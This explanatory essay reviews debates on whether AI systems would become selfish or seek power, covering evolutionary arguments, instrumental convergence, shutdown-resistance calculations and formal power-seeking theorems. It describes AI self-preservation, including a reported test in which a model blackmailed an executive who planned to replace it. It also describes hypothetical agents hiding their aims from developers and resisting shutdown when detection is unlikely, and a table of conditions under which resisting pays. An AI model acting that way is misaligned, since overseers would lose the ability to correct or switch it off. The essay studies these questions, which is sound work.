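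"Selfish" has a broad meaning in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses it for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well, because they lose some control over how the successor works. The AI needs no ambition to do this, so evidence that AIs are "selfish" in this sense is not evidence that a machine will defend itself against its owners.

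In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and when a dog attacks people, they often kill it or stop it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think the important question is who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates, and a domestic animal that escapes and breeds freely has "gone feral". By this standard, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

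Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI systems evolve, but his prediction that they will become selfish assumes that nobody guides the process. The criticism seems right. It doesn't show that domesticated machines are safe, and the two philosophers don't claim that it does. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

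Commercial competition need not favour dangerous products either. Flying has become much safer in a competitive industry, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can go wrong in many more ways than an aeroplane, and that engineers understand much less about how it works. They reply that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history and still shaped their animals and crops, though breeding sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. However, customers who would notice a plane crash or a potato that made them ill may not notice an AI system gaining a little more influence over their decisions, so they may not punish the company responsible.

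Hendrycks is right only if systems that gain influence at people's expense spread more than others and pass this trait on, generation after generation, without developers stopping them. Boudry and Friederich are right only if people control which systems get copied and are willing and able to select against the dangerous traits. The present situation is closer to what Boudry and Friederich describe, at least for models that companies train and keep on their own computers. This is less clear for models that anyone can download, copy and modify.

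*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of an ecosystem. As Boudry recounts, it has produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and forms of deception that nobody designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It uses a language model to produce modified versions of coding agents and tests each version on programming tasks. Müller and colleagues think that techniques like this are moving towards an ecosystem, but Boudry considers it breeding because people choose the tests.

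Müller and colleagues also question the comparison with farm animals. People breed sheep and cattle for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control them. But people select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. And once a model is available, online platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention or evade filters, whatever its developers wanted. Boudry answers that many breeders with different preferences are still breeders, just as thousands of people produced the various breeds of dog. If a criminal selects an AI for its ability to attack computers, the harm still comes from the criminal's intentions.

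However, breeders can select only for traits they can observe, and a system that understands how people are selecting it could hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is circular, because a system would have to be selfish already to want to hide its selfishness. But a system could have reason to hide any aim that its developers would remove, including one that has nothing to do with itself. Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish if its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals. A machine that valued its existence only as a means to something else would not be selfish by this definition, and they explicitly leave that possibility outside their paper. Breeding might even favor such machines. If a company keeps whichever version completes the most tasks, it may end up with one that is very good at getting past obstacles, including people.

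Nearly everyone in this debate would be alarmed by unsupervised competition among machines. Boudry and Friederich describe the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's idea of "Robotic Park", a walled-off area where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce. They expect this to produce machines that strive for dominance and resist being switched off. Slate, however, recommends a similar arrangement, a "lethally complex" environment that kills off ineffective robots, as a way to give machines feelings and eventually morals. The idea isn't absurd, since evolution did give some animals a sense of fairness, but it gave them a determination to survive long before that.

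Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them deliberately. Attempts to destroy them would then favour those hardest to destroy, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. Steels is more worried, because AI systems could pass on improvements they acquire and design new ones without waiting for random mutations. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, reports that he and his co-authors want humans to have absolute control over AI reproduction.

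*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying affordable precautions against irreversible damage. Boudry dislikes this principle because it tends to ignore what people lose by being cautious, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. To apply such a ban, regulators would need to tell when a system has become capable of evolving, and *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) points out that they have no measurable threshold for this.

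### Self-protection without an instinct

In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry contrasts natural selection, which is known to produce selfish creatures, with instrumental convergence, which he thinks rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. The usual reply is that instrumental convergence needs no particular motivation. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that an agent can avoid destruction through planning as well as through a survival instinct. A robot that has to fetch coffee can work out that it won't be able to if a truck hits it. A chess program can beat you without feeling competitive.

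This reply doesn't require the machine to want anything in the human sense. Bostrom's taxpayers fill out their returns without feeling an urge to do so. To protect itself, a machine would have to predict that someone might stop it and that its goal would then go unmet, and it would need a way to prevent this. Such a machine would protect itself even if Boden and Slate are right that machines feel nothing.

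However, a machine gains nothing by staying on if its goal covers only the current chess move, or only what happens while it is running. Boudry's objection is strongest here, and he proposes that designers make every goal conditional in this way. He also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who observes that a modern AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop, with no lasting entity behind them. But a lasting goal may be enough without a lasting entity. A shipping company can defend its interests for a century, long after its original staff have left, because each new employee takes over the same aims and records. Short-lived models with a shared task and shared notes could work in the same way.

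It also matters in practice whether self-protection comes from an instinct or a plan. People who are afraid of death usually avoid it even when dying would serve their aims. A machine that protected itself only as part of a plan would let people switch it off, or switch itself off, whenever that served its goal, so in some situations it would be easier to live with than an animal. But an animal stops hunting when it has eaten enough, and it can be frightened away. The machine would have no reason to stop unless its goal gave it one, and a threat would deter it only if it endangered that goal.

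### Gorillas, conquest and human restraint

Pessimists use evolved creatures as evidence too. Russell's "gorilla problem" is that human survival could come to depend on machines, just as the survival of gorillas now depends on humans, a closely related but more intelligent species. Others compare people's prospects with those of Indigenous peoples in the Americas after Europeans arrived. In his Human Progress essay, Boudry objects that these comparisons assume what they are supposed to show, because they involve evolved creatures with evolved ambitions.

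Boudry is right about the conquest of the Americas, where the invaders wanted land, wealth and status for human reasons. The gorilla comparison holds up somewhat better because part of it doesn't depend on motives. If one species becomes much more capable than another, the weaker one's future depends on what the stronger one does. That would also be true of machines, but we can't infer from the comparison what they would do. More hopeful comparisons have the same problem. The writer Noah Smith imagines that future AIs might keep people as well-cared-for pets, and Boudry reasonably asks why a machine would want a pet.

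Optimists overlook that a purely rational machine would lack people's good motives as well as their bad ones. Suppose that a landlord could make more money by cutting off an elderly tenant's heating until she moved out. Most landlords wouldn't do it, even if they were certain to get away with it, because they would feel sorry for her or ashamed. A machine whose only goal was rental income would have neither feeling. It would compare the higher rent with the likely fine and the cost of finding a new tenant, and would turn off the heating if that was more profitable.

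Zador and LeCun suggest that humans might think of intelligence as an aid to cooperation if they had evolved from elephants. But evolution produced both the companionship of female elephants and the fighting of males, so a machine that never evolved has no inherited reason to seek companionship or to fight.

### Motives learned from human writing

Language models did not evolve, but they learned to predict text written by people who did, which gives human motives another way to influence machines. In one test, a model playing an email agent blackmailed an executive who planned to replace it. Boudry attributes this to the model continuing a story in the way its training text suggested. He quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model in a story about a rogue AI will write like one, just as it would write like a lover in a romance novel.

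Boudry argues that this isn't really deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else is deceptive because the mimicry helps spread its genes, but a language model has nothing comparable at stake. The distinction is useful in biology, but it would do little to console someone who had lost their savings. Like Mitchell, Boudry accepts that role-play can be dangerous, and in his Human Progress essay he advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to people's emails and bank accounts.

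Human writing also contains much kindness and restraint, which models can imitate. People's motives are therefore a better guide to a language model than to the purely rational machine in the original question, but they are not a reliable guide, because the motive a model imitates can depend on how someone describes the situation. This suggests a way to tell imitation from planning. If a model protects itself only when the scenario reads like a thriller, it is probably imitating the characters in thrillers. If it protects itself in a dull scenario where staying switched on would help it finish its task, and stops when that would no longer help, planning is the better explanation. Even then, the model may have learned to plan from people, since human writing is full of characters who work out how to survive long enough to get what they want.

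## How an ordinary goal leads to self-protection and acquiring resources

The chess robot that Omohundro introduced in 2008 protects itself entirely by planning. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a later essay, describes what the robot would do. The robot's utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players.

### The chess robot

The chess robot has reason to keep people from unplugging it, because it would win no more games and so would rate that future very low. This weakens the assurance roboticists often give visitors who are nervous about safety, that they can always unplug the machine. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has reason to stop the roboticist permanently, since its utility function assigns no penalty to murder.

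The same reasoning applies to lesser kinds of damage. The robot would keep its data in several places, defend itself against hackers and learn to notice when people are deceiving it. It might also copy itself so that losing one machine would matter less. Each copy would usually still try to survive, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to chess than of any other copy's.

Omohundro calls the utility function the most precious part of the system. The chess robot would resist any attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. He says a system might accept a change to its goals when the alternative is worse. A very poor system might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals if its enemy would otherwise destroy it.

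The robot also needs computing power, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro concludes that it would have reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would want resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them first. It would also want to use them well, for example by finding a better search algorithm, which takes effort to discover once and then helps in every later game. It would divide its resources among tasks so that an extra unit helped equally in each. If another hour on openings would win more games than another hour on endgames, it should move time from endgames to openings. Eventually it would redesign itself completely.

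He calls these tendencies "drives" because a system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them. If nothing does, he expects the robot to behave like a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". He proposes giving machines cooperative goals and setting up laws for them like those that restrain human sociopaths.

Parts of this argument are much more secure than others. Omohundro has also put each drive into a single sentence, and the sentences share a pattern: if your goal is to play good chess, and doing something would help you play better, then you should try to do it. That is hard to dispute, but whether robbing a bank would help depends on more than how useful money is. If the robot tries and fails, the police may impound it permanently, and it would play no more chess. Because its utility function has no penalty for murder, the robot won't reject murder for its own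 sake, but it may still reject it because the police would come. Omohundro moves too quickly from the claim that the robot has a reason to kill to the conclusion that it will.

### Bostrom's list

Bostrom states the general claim more cautiously. He argues that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five such goals and gives exceptions to each.

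*Self-preservation* helps an agent whose goal extends into the future, because an agent that still exists can usually do something to further that goal. But a program that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal survives.

This makes keeping its goals more basic than survival for such an agent. An agent that still has its present goal tomorrow is more likely to act on it then. But Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent would deliberately change its goals. For example, an agent that wants partners to trust it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify the change. Purely instrumental reasoning could therefore produce an agent that keeps its word even when breaking it would serve its other goals better. An agent might also delete a part of its utility function that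 takes up a lot of memory and almost never affects a decision.

*Better thinking* improves most plans, and so does better information. The standard measure of a piece of information's value is the expected utility of the best choice with it minus the expected utility of the best choice without it. Information that would never change any of the agent's decisions therefore has no value. The hypothetical agent that calculates pi had to choose between its own computer, worth 100 points, and a rented cluster, worth 146 on average. Suppose it could find out in advance whether the cluster would break down. It would rent in the 70% of cases where the cluster works and use its own computer in the rest, for an average of 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170 points. The information is therefore worth 170 − 146 = 24 points to the agent.

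An agent can therefore reach a point where it needs no more intelligence. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

*Better technology* lets an agent get more of what it values from the same materials. It also takes effort to acquire and learn, and what counts as better depends on the agent's goals. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have been perfectly rational, because the looms made their skills worthless.

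The last item on the list is *resources*. Bostrom argues that even a machine without the concern for status behind much human greed might not stop at a modest amount, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences around the planet and computers to plan its use. This could take very few resources to begin, since a single self-copying space probe could start the whole process. He adds that agents without such technology, or with equally capable rivals, may often find that more resources aren't worth the effort. No present system can launch such a probe, though computing time on a badly protected server may already be easy to get.

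Bostrom does not claim that anyone could foresee the specific actions such an agent would take. We might predict that it would try to get more computing power, but not whether it would buy, borrow or steal that power.

### The coffee robot

The chess robot and the pi calculator have goals that never end, so it is less surprising that they seek more resources. Russell's well-known coffee robot has a small, ordinary task, yet it still avoids trucks, only because it couldn't deliver the coffee if one hit it.

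*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, points out that a well-functioning mind keeps an instrumental goal only while it is useful. A robot that avoids trucks so that it can deliver coffee has no further reason to avoid them once the coffee is delivered, unless someone will want another cup.

Until then, the robot has some reason to stay intact, but we can't infer from this how far it would go to protect itself. Simple precautions, such as looking both ways before crossing the road, wouldn't be worrying.

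### When resisting shutdown pays

Suppose that a finished task is worth 1 to an agent and an unfinished one is worth 0. If the agent leaves the off switch alone, there is a probability *p* that people switch it off before it finishes. It can instead resist, for example by locking the door to the room with the switch. Resisting works unless people detect it, which they do with probability *d*, and then they end the task. Resisting also costs the agent *c* in time and effort, whether or not it works. The expected utilities are:

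EU(comply) = 1 − p

EU(resist) = 1 − d − c

The agent resists only if d + c is less than p. Invented values for these variables illustrate how the same agent, with the same goal, can resist or not.

| Situation | p | d | c | Comply | Resist | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown fairly likely, little supervision | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.93 | Resist |
| Shutdown fairly likely, close supervision | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.58 | Comply |
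| Shutdown unlikely, little supervision | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 | Comply |
| Shutdown certain, very close supervision | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 | Resist |

In the middle two rows, pure means-end reasoning favours leaving the switch alone. The claim that every goal-directed machine would fight its operators is therefore wrong, even for machines that have no goal beyond their task.

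In the last row, the agent knows that people are about to switch it off and that they would catch it nine times out of ten if it resisted. It still resists, because complying is worth nothing to it. People can't deter it by threatening to end the task, since they are going to do that anyway. A different threat would work only if the agent's goal covered something besides the task.

Longer tasks also make resistance more attractive. A 1% daily chance of shutdown adds up to about 63% over a hundred-day task. With d = 0.20 and c = 0.02, an agent that chose once at the start would comply on tasks shorter than 25 days and resist on longer ones. This assumes that hiding the resistance is no harder over a long task than over a short one, an assumption that favors resistance.

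The calculation changes again if someone else might finish the job. Suppose a replacement has a 90% chance of completing the task after a shutdown. In the first row of the table, complying then fails only if people switch the agent off *and* the replacement fails, so it is worth 1 − 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.97. Resisting is still worth 0.93, so the agent complies. Similarly, if a second robot can fetch the coffee, the coffee robot may not need to survive for its goal to be met.

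The agent complies only because it has calculated that compliance serves its goal better than resistance, so it will behave well only while that remains true. A more skilful agent would be harder to catch and would lose less by resisting, so both d and c would fall. Bostrom warns that an agent's conduct could turn sinister as soon as cooperation stopped being the best means to its goal. People who watch an agent closely and see it leave its off switch alone learn something about d, but not much about what the agent would do unobserved.

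### When an agent has enough

A similar calculation shows when an agent stops acquiring resources. Suppose the first unit adds 1/2 to the agent's chance of finishing its task, the second adds 1/4, and the *k*-th adds 1/2ᵏ. Acquiring each unit subtracts 0.01 from the agent's utility, on a scale where finishing the task is worth 1. The sixth unit adds 1/64, or about 0.016, which is more than 0.01, but the seventh adds only 1/128, or about 0.008. The agent therefore stops after six units, with a 98.4% chance of success.

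Now suppose that each unit lets the agent make another paperclip, and that every paperclip is worth 0.02 no matter how many the agent already has. Every unit then brings a net gain of 0.01, so the agent never stops acquiring them.

The two agents could be equally intelligent and equally indifferent to people. Most of the difference comes from their goals. Finishing the task has a *bounded* value, meaning the agent can get only a limited amount of utility from it, and each unit brings it closer to that limit. The number of paperclips is *unbounded*, so there is always more to gain.

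Even when the goal's value is bounded, an agent can take many units if each one costs little. If each unit cost the first agent one millionth instead of 0.01, it would take 19 units rather than six. That number stays modest only because the agent's gains shrink so quickly. Suppose instead that the *k*-th unit added 1/(k(k + 1)), so that the first added 1/2, the next 1/6 and the next 1/12. The total could still never exceed 1, but the agent would take nine units at a cost of 0.01 each and 999 at a cost of one millionth each.

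Even an agent with a very limited goal has no reason to stop acquiring resources if acquiring them has no downside. Bostrom's example is an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check would make it only slightly more certain, but it would keep checking, and keep acquiring resources to do so, because no other action would serve its goal better.

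Costs can also stop an agent with an unbounded goal. If each unit were harder to get than the last, with the *n*-th costing 0.0001 × *n*, the agent that makes as many paperclips as possible would stop at about 200 units. But any improvement in its methods would raise that number, and halving its costs would raise it to about 400. In the first example, where each gain is half the previous one, halving the cost would lead the agent to take only one more unit.

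When the agent decides whether to take a unit of a resource, it ignores what other people would lose unless they can make it worse off for doing so, just as it ignores the neighbours' sleep in the pi example.

### The timing problem

These calculations assume that the agent still has its goal when it carries out its plan. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. Defenders of instrumental convergence assume only that an agent is *means-rational*, meaning it takes suitable means to its ends. The paper argues that such an agent can drop its goal without making any mistake.

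Suppose an agent has the goal on Monday of painting a fence by Friday, but gives the goal up that night. On Monday it has not yet failed to paint the fence. On Friday the fence is unpainted, but painting it is no longer the agent's goal. So the agent never fails to serve a goal it has at the time. By the same reasoning, a chess robot that let someone turn it into a checkers robot would not have acted irrationally.

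Many philosophers think that rationality requires people either to take the necessary means to their ends or to give up those ends. A student who wants to be a doctor but refuses to study chemistry is being incoherent, and she can fix that by studying chemistry or by giving up medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* notes that what it would be coherent for someone to do may differ from what they have reason to do. The student might therefore be coherent in giving up medicine even if she has excellent reasons to become a doctor.

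Critics of the timing argument reply that the agent makes its mistake on Monday night, when it decides to drop the goal. At that moment it still wants the fence painted, and it can foresee that nobody will paint the fence if it drops the goal. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to something the agent still wants, and it fails to take that means.

We judge a plan by what the planner wanted and expected at the time, and by that standard the agent's decision on Monday night was a bad one. A defender can answer that the agent never fails at a goal while it has that goal, since the failure always comes later. But a decision can be irrational whether or not it leads to failure, because luck can make a careful plan fail or a foolish one succeed.

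The critics have a further reply, which is easiest to see with numbers. An agent makes ten paperclips a day and has ten days left. It can keep its goal and make 100 paperclips. Or it can make ten today and then switch to baking cakes, of which it would bake 20 a day for nine days. Whether it should switch depends on how it scores the future:

- If it counts only today's paperclips, both options score 10, and it has no reason to prefer either.
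- If it counts all the paperclips there will ever be, keeping the goal scores 100 and switching scores 10.
- If it scores each day by whatever goal it will have on that day, keeping the goal scores 100 and switching scores 10 + 180 = 190.

The agent that counts only today's paperclips can drop its goal without losing anything, but is so short-sighted that it could hardly carry out a long plan. The agent that scores each day by that day's goal would have reason to switch to whichever goal was easiest, much like Menezes's machine that gives itself infinite utility. The usual argument concerns an agent that counts all future paperclips, which has an obvious reason to keep its goal. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a decision-theoretic analysis by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, also finds that instrumental rationality favours keeping one's desires.

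Defenders can still say that an agent can have a goal without judging the whole future by it. Perhaps a machine could aim for painted fences only while it had that aim, and not mind losing it. The disagreement is then about what a goal is. Many people would say that an agent doesn't really have the goal of painting a fence if it doesn't mind whether the fence ever gets painted. But it isn't obvious that machines must have goals in the way people do, and a machine so weakly attached to its aims would be easier to correct.

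In any case, people can't rely much on the timing problem for protection. Southan and his co-authors argue that a machine could drop a goal without being irrational, but they don't claim that it would. Even if they are right, a machine might keep its goals because of how it was trained. Their argument also addresses only one item on Bostrom's list, so the chess robot would still have reason to guard its plug until it lost interest in chess.

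### What it takes to promote a goal

As Nathaniel Sharadin reads Bostrom, almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, because doing so would promote its goal, whatever the goal was. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that we can't assess this argument until we know what it means to "promote" a goal.

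The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Sharadin uses the example of Artie, who has applied for a job at Princeton, to show how hard it is to choose that baseline. Suppose the baseline is doing nothing, and the department will hire Artie only if he doesn't pester it. Doing nothing is then the only way for him to get the job, but it doesn't count as promoting his goal, because it can't make success more likely than the baseline does.

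Suppose instead that we compare an action with whatever Artie would do otherwise. Emailing the head of department would certainly get him the job, but if he didn't, he would email the dean, who would also make sure he got it. On this account, emailing the head does not promote his goal, even though it guarantees success.

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative. Writing to the head promotes Artie's goal relative to writing to the college president, who would turn him down, but not relative to writing to the dean.

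The claim that one option serves a goal better than another can sound alarming but be harmless if the agent is unlikely to face that choice. In Sharadin's example, eating human flesh would serve almost any goal of a man called Brett better than eating poison would. This is a reason to avoid Brett only if he is likely to have to choose between the two.

Sharadin thinks Bostrom's claim about resources is similar. Acquiring extreme resources *rather than none* would help with almost any goal, but agents will rarely have to choose between the two, and people could make sure of this by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. Acquiring extreme resources *rather than moderate ones* would be dangerous, but it doesn't help with most ordinary goals. A million dollars is no more useful than one dollar if you want to buy a stick of gum right now, and it may be worse if you want to belong to the middle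 class.

One could avoid the word "promote", since an agent that maximises expected utility compares all its available options and nobody has to choose an alternative for it. But the claim about almost any goal still doesn't follow. The agent that stopped after six units also preferred a moderate amount to an extreme one, because of what its goal was worth and what it had to give up to get resources. Sharadin is right that we can't predict how many resources an agent will seek without knowing something about its goal.

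Sharadin also considers a different account of promotion, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. If someone's goal is to count every grain of sand, each grain she counts brings the world closer to fitting that goal. Getting rich does not, so it doesn't promote her goal. Taken alone, this account would also imply that buying a train ticket doesn't promote your goal of being in Paris, because the ticket only makes it more likely that you will get there. But buying the ticket plainly helps. Sharadin accepts that defenders of the account usually combine it with one based on probability, which again raises the question of which alternatives an action should be compared with.

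The basic income is a weak point in his reply. It might satisfy an agent that wants gum, but an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would spend the income on paperclips and look for more. Sharadin calls goals like the second "open-ended" and makes two further points about them.

Sharadin argues that having resources is different from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars, but he would rather not try to get them, because attempts to acquire extreme resources are difficult and can fail disastrously. Suppose an agent could make 10 paperclips with a modest plan that works 90% of the time, or 100 with an ambitious plan that destroys the agent if it fails. The modest plan yields 9 paperclips on average. If the ambitious plan has a 5% chance of working, it yields only 5 on average, so the agent should choose the modest plan. But it should switch once the ambitious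 plan's chance of success rises above 9%. Sharadin's point is a good reason not to expect today's weaker systems to attempt anything so ambitious, but it becomes less reassuring as machines grow more capable.

He also suspects that many of these reasons to acquire resources are extremely weak, and he may well be right. A weak reason can still determine what an agent does if nothing counts against it, as with the agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. In practice, something usually does, even if it is only the cost of electricity.

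Sharadin also argues that Bostrom gives no reason to think superintelligent agents would mostly have open-ended goals. This is a gap in an argument meant to work for almost any goal. Researchers have tried to fill it with theorems about goals picked at random, but people don't pick goals for machines at random. A travel agency gives an agent a bounded goal if it asks it to book a flight for under $300, and an open-ended goal if it asks it to make as much profit as possible.

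## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Nobody knows what final goals future machines will have, so several researchers assume nothing about an agent's goal. They draw one at random and work out what most agents created this way would do. If most would avoid shutdown, we would have some reason to expect the same of a machine whose goal we don't know.

Suppose an agent can either be switched off or stay on and settle in a workshop, a library or a garden. How much it values each of these four final outcomes is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each. Each outcome is equally likely to get the highest number, so the chance that the agent values shutdown most is one in four. With 99 places to settle instead of three, the chance would be one in a hundred.

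On average, these agents value shutdown exactly as much as they value the library. Most of them avoid shutdown because it is a single outcome, while staying on can lead to several.

The numbers don't have to come from an even draw. Any four different values, such as 10, 7, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 different orders. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of them, which is again one in four. Each ordering is called a *permutation*, and most of the theorems are about what happens across all the permutations of an agent's values.

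### Power as the ability to reach many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of counting into general theorems about *Markov decision processes*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and a set of actions, and the agent's current state and action determine the probability of each next state. A reward function R gives each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives each time it is in that state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts 90% as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts 81%. An agent is *optimal* if it always chooses actions that maximize its total discounted reward.

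The main example is a small map. From the starting point, the agent can go left, go right, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. The right side has two spots, and the agent can stay at either one or move between them. The left side also has two spots, but the agent can stay at only one of them. If it visits the other, it has to step straight back out.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

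POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from state *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent gets that whatever it does next. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

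Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A spot on the right has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two rewards, and the better of two random numbers averages 2/3. The spot on the left where the agent can stay has a power of about 0.58 for an agent that looks far ahead, because the agent can spend at most half its time at the other spot. If the agent could choose freely among *n* spots, its power would be *n*/(*n* + 1), so each added spot would increase its power by less than the one before, from 1/6 for the second spot to 1/110 for the tenth.

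### The two theorems

The right side of the map offers more options than the left in a precise sense. If you rename the spots, everything the agent can do on the left has a counterpart on the right, where the agent can also settle at a second spot. Turner and colleagues describe this by saying that the right *contains a copy* of the left. They prove two main results about such cases:

- A state whose options contain a copy of another state's options has at least as much power for most reward functions.
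- If two actions lead into separate regions that the agent can't enter in any other way, and one region contains a copy of the other, then entering the larger region is optimal for at least as many reward functions.

The proof depends on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of the left-hand spots with those of their counterparts on the right makes going right better. Each permutation of the rewards that favours the left can therefore be paired with its own permutation that favours the right, so at least as many permutations favour the right as the left. Usually more favour the right, because some permutations put the highest reward on the extra spot there.

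"Most" is a weaker claim here than in ordinary speech, because the theorems guarantee only that the larger region wins or ties the vote, and a win could be narrow. Turner and colleagues think the tendency is probably stronger in more complicated environments, but leave this to future work. The tendency also depends on foresight. When γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, and each action on the map leads to just one next state. With independent random rewards, it is then as likely to go left as right, however many options lie beyond.

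The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to settle permanently in any particular state when they could settle in others. They may still pass through that state, but they can't leave shutdown once they enter it, so most of them must avoid it altogether. Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going left leads only to the "game over" screen, while other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

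The same mathematics predicts some good behaviour. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

An agent can be optimal without seeking power, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. One path leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three final states. Another leads more directly to two of the three. The junction has more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3, but only a third of random agents go there. The other two thirds prefer one of the two nearer states, which they reach sooner by the other path. Similarly, a medical degree gives someone many options, but it only delays them if they want to be a plumber.

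### What the theorems leave unproved

These results are not about money, computers or land. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also say that nobody yet formally understands whether agents that seek power in their sense tend to take it from others. They say explicitly that they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power, since trained systems are rarely optimal and can rarely observe everything relevant to their task. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares have a separate model of resources.

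Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed part of this limitation. They considered a range of decision-makers, from optimal ones to ones that choose at random or learn from experience, and found that many are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing their goal changes the outcome. If most of the possible outcomes are of one kind, a retargetable decision-maker will reach an outcome of that kind for most goals. This makes the results relevant to imperfect agents, but they still describe what happens across many possible goals, not what happens with the one a developer chooses.

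### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems do little to show that machines are dangerous. Turner and colleagues count an agent as seeking power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Proving that most agents seek this kind of power doesn't show that they would harm anyone, let alone disempower humanity.

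Thorstad also objects to the counting. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave it, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

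In the small case, suppose nine Dreamland states replace shutdown, while the workshop, the library and the garden remain. The highest of the twelve random values falls in Dreamland nine times out of twelve, so three in four agents would go there and never come back, whereas only one in four would have accepted shutdown.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then we could remove the danger just by telling our machines about Dreamland. Or they can say that a clever agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but points out that it means giving up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

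The second reply is better. If an agent gives all nine Dreamland states the same value, they count as one outcome, and Dreamland is best for one agent in four, just as shutdown was. But then we have to treat the alternatives to shutdown the same way. Pac-Man's thousands of endings count separately only if the agent cares about the differences between them. The number of outcomes the agent values differently is what matters, and the mathematics can't determine that number, because whoever builds the model decides what counts as a separate state.

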